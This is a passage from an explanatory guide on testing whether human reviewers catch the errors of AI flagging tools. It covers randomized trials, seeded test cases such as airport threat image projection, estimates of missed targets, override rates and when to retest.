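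Suspending an account also hides the answer, but Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this with random assignment. Suppose the platform gives reviewers the tool's flags for 1,000 randomly chosen reports and withholds them for another 1,000:

```
                    Left open   Later commit fraud   Innocent, left open
Without the tool       885              30                  855
With the tool          895              25                  870
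```

Both groups contain the same number of innocent accounts, apart from chance differences. If reviewers with the tool left 15 more innocent accounts open, they must have suspended 15 fewer. The platform can therefore compare false positives without knowing which suspensions were wrong, though it would need far more than 2,000 reports to rule out chance. The method depends on seeing what happens after a case is cleared, which is easier for a platform whose users complain about fraud than for an intelligence service.

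Dstl found controlled experiments on intelligence analysis less useful than it had hoped. Few military analysts were free to take part, getting permission took a long time, and there could be too few results for statistical significance. Researchers also rarely knew what would have happened if an analyst had decided differently, or what the right decision was. Dstl turned to watching and interviewing analysts, asking them about their workload, and trying tools in real use.

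Those methods can show that a tool is confusing or that analysts have stopped using it, but they can't measure errors the analysts don't notice. Dstl's obstacles are real for mysteries but smaller for puzzles such as record matching. Ten analysts who each spend five hours judging 100 old pairs of records, at three minutes a pair, produce 1,000 decisions.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer that the service mixes in with real work. Airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener learns at once whether the item was fictional.

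Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners saw at one airport over four years. They compared the scores with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than they found of the inserted images. Scores on inserted test cases are therefore better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real cases they catch.

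Comparing individuals takes many seeded cases. With about 100 images per screener, reliability was 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test that is k times as long:

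```
new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

Raising r from 0.7 to 0.9 takes a k of about 3.9, or 390 images. If eight reviewers share 1,090 flags a week and 3% of what they see is seeded, each gets about four seeded cases a week and takes six months to reach 100. The service can judge the team much sooner. The airport also needed more images as average scores rose towards and past 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good screeners from very good ones.

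The airport's system inserted only threats, so it could not measure false alarms. A service should also insert innocent cases that look suspicious, such as a journalist who travels like a courier. Otherwise a reviewer who confirms everything would get a perfect score.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends creating a seeded error by changing one thing in a verified answer. For example, a tester could change "Dino" to "Dina" in one sentence of a checked assessment. The reviewer should have to point to the error, so that she gets no credit for rejecting the draft for the wrong reason. The same protocol compares reviewers given ordinary instructions with reviewers asked to look for errors. If only the second group finds the mistake, reviewers can catch it but don't normally look for it.

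The software must remove every seeded case before it can affect a real person or add a tie to a real network. Becker and colleagues found that seeding itself improves detection, so a service that seeds cases only during an inspection will measure its team when it is more alert than usual.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Seeded flags test the reviewer, but not whether the tool flagged the right accounts in the first place. In the search of a million accounts, the tool missed 10 targets among about 999,000 it did not flag. If an auditor examines 10,000 of those at random, the expected number of targets in the sample is 0.1, so she will almost certainly find none. The rule of three gives the most that could plausibly remain after a sample of n finds nothing:

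```
Upper limit = 3 / n × accounts not flagged
            = 3 / 10,000 × 999,000
            = about 300
```

The tool found 90 targets. Its hit rate is 100% if it missed none and 23% if it missed 300. An auditor can't distinguish between these two cases with ten thousand reviews. To rule out even 10 missed targets, the auditor would have to examine about 260,000 accounts and find nothing, which would take more than 43,000 hours at ten minutes per account.

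The auditor will find more missed targets by reading the accounts that scored just below the threshold. If 6 of the 10 missed targets are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged accounts, she might find 5 of them. This helps her catch targets and decide whether the threshold is too high, but it doesn't let her estimate how many targets are among the other 989,000 accounts. A courier who never travels may score near zero because the tool looks for travel. In the food-assistance simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, reviewing unflagged cases helped even when the AI flagged every error it could detect. The auditor should therefore keep part of her sample random, even though that part will usually contain no targets.

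An agency can also check the tool against targets identified by other means. Suppose informants and foreign police identify 20 couriers over two years, and the tool had flagged 14 of them. That suggests a hit rate of 70%, with a plausible range of 46% to 88%. The estimate is fair only if those 20 were no easier for the tool to find than other couriers.

### Agreement, overrides and time

Most services already record how often reviewers agree with the tool. The number means little alone, as two invented services show:

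| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommendations the reviewer rejects | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| Seeded errors the reviewer rejects, out of 50 | 45 | 7 |
| Wrong recommendations (unknown to the service) | 22 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations the reviewer accepts | 2 | 130 |

Service A has an excellent tool and a careful reviewer, while Service B has a mediocre tool and an inattentive reviewer. Seeded errors can distinguish the two services, and also help to estimate how many wrong recommendations the reviewer missed. If a reviewer catches 7 of 50 seeded errors, or 14%, her 20 rejections imply about 143 wrong recommendations in all. This assumes that her rejections were right and that the seeded errors were as hard to spot as real ones.

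The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A log of the reasons for each override helps, but the service also needs evidence about approvals, such as which records the reviewer opened.

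Frequent overrides are also a warning sign when a system makes decisions, but not when it only proposes cases for review. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, advises in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) against putting a system into service if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. Rosa's tool only proposes cases, and she should reject most of its flags because 92% are false. She confirms 17%, and if that rose to 50% with no change in the tool, her supervisor should find out why.

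Short review times can mean that reviewers are careless or that a better display lets them work faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display. People using it found an AI agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A more telling sign of carelessness is spending as little time on difficult files as on easy ones, or approving a file without opening the evidence.

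Differences between reviewers are informative only if the service assigns cases at random. If it does, and Rosa confirms 17% of her flags while Sam confirms 40%, they are applying different standards or differ in skill. To find out which, the service can give both of them the same seeded cases, some real and some innocent, and calculate each reviewer's skill (d′) and strictness (c).

### When to test again

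The EDPS recommends re-evaluating oversight whenever the system changes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* leaves open how often to repeat a full test, which is expensive. A service can match the test to the change:

| Change | What may be different | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The kinds of mistake the tool makes | All three arms |
| New threshold | The number of flags and how hard they are | The tool alone, and both together |
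| New opponent tactic | Which cases everyone misses | Seeded cases that use the tactic |
| Staff turnover | Reviewers' skill and strictness | Seeded cases, before new staff decide real ones |

Changing the match threshold can change how many possible matches reviewers have to check. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold for the national face search after learning of its bias in September 2024. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. The percentages don't show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. The chiefs could have estimated this by running closed cases at both thresholds,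 with and without reviewers.

### If the reviewer adds nothing

The results of a failed test often show why it failed. If one reviewer misses seeded errors that her colleagues catch, she may need training. If everyone misses them, the screen probably lacks the evidence needed to catch them. A reviewer who separates real cases from false ones well but is too strict needs to know the consequences of each kind of mistake. A reviewer who does well only in the morning needs fewer cases. The service should fix the problem and repeat the test on new cases, because reviewers may remember the old ones.

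While it does so, it should fall back on whichever arm made the less costly mistakes. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as manual work. If the second test also fails, the choice depends on which arm did best:

- If the tool alone is better, reviewers should stop approving individual cases and audit random samples instead, provided the law allows it and nobody has to answer for each decision.
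- If people alone are better, the service should switch the tool off, unless it saves enough time to justify the extra mistakes. On accuracy alone, the court in Dane County had no reason to keep its tool.
- If no arm meets the standard that the service set before the test, it should stop making these decisions until one does.

If a person must be accountable for each decision, as with an arrest, the service should keep the reviewer but stop telling courts and inspectors that human review protects people from the tool's errors.
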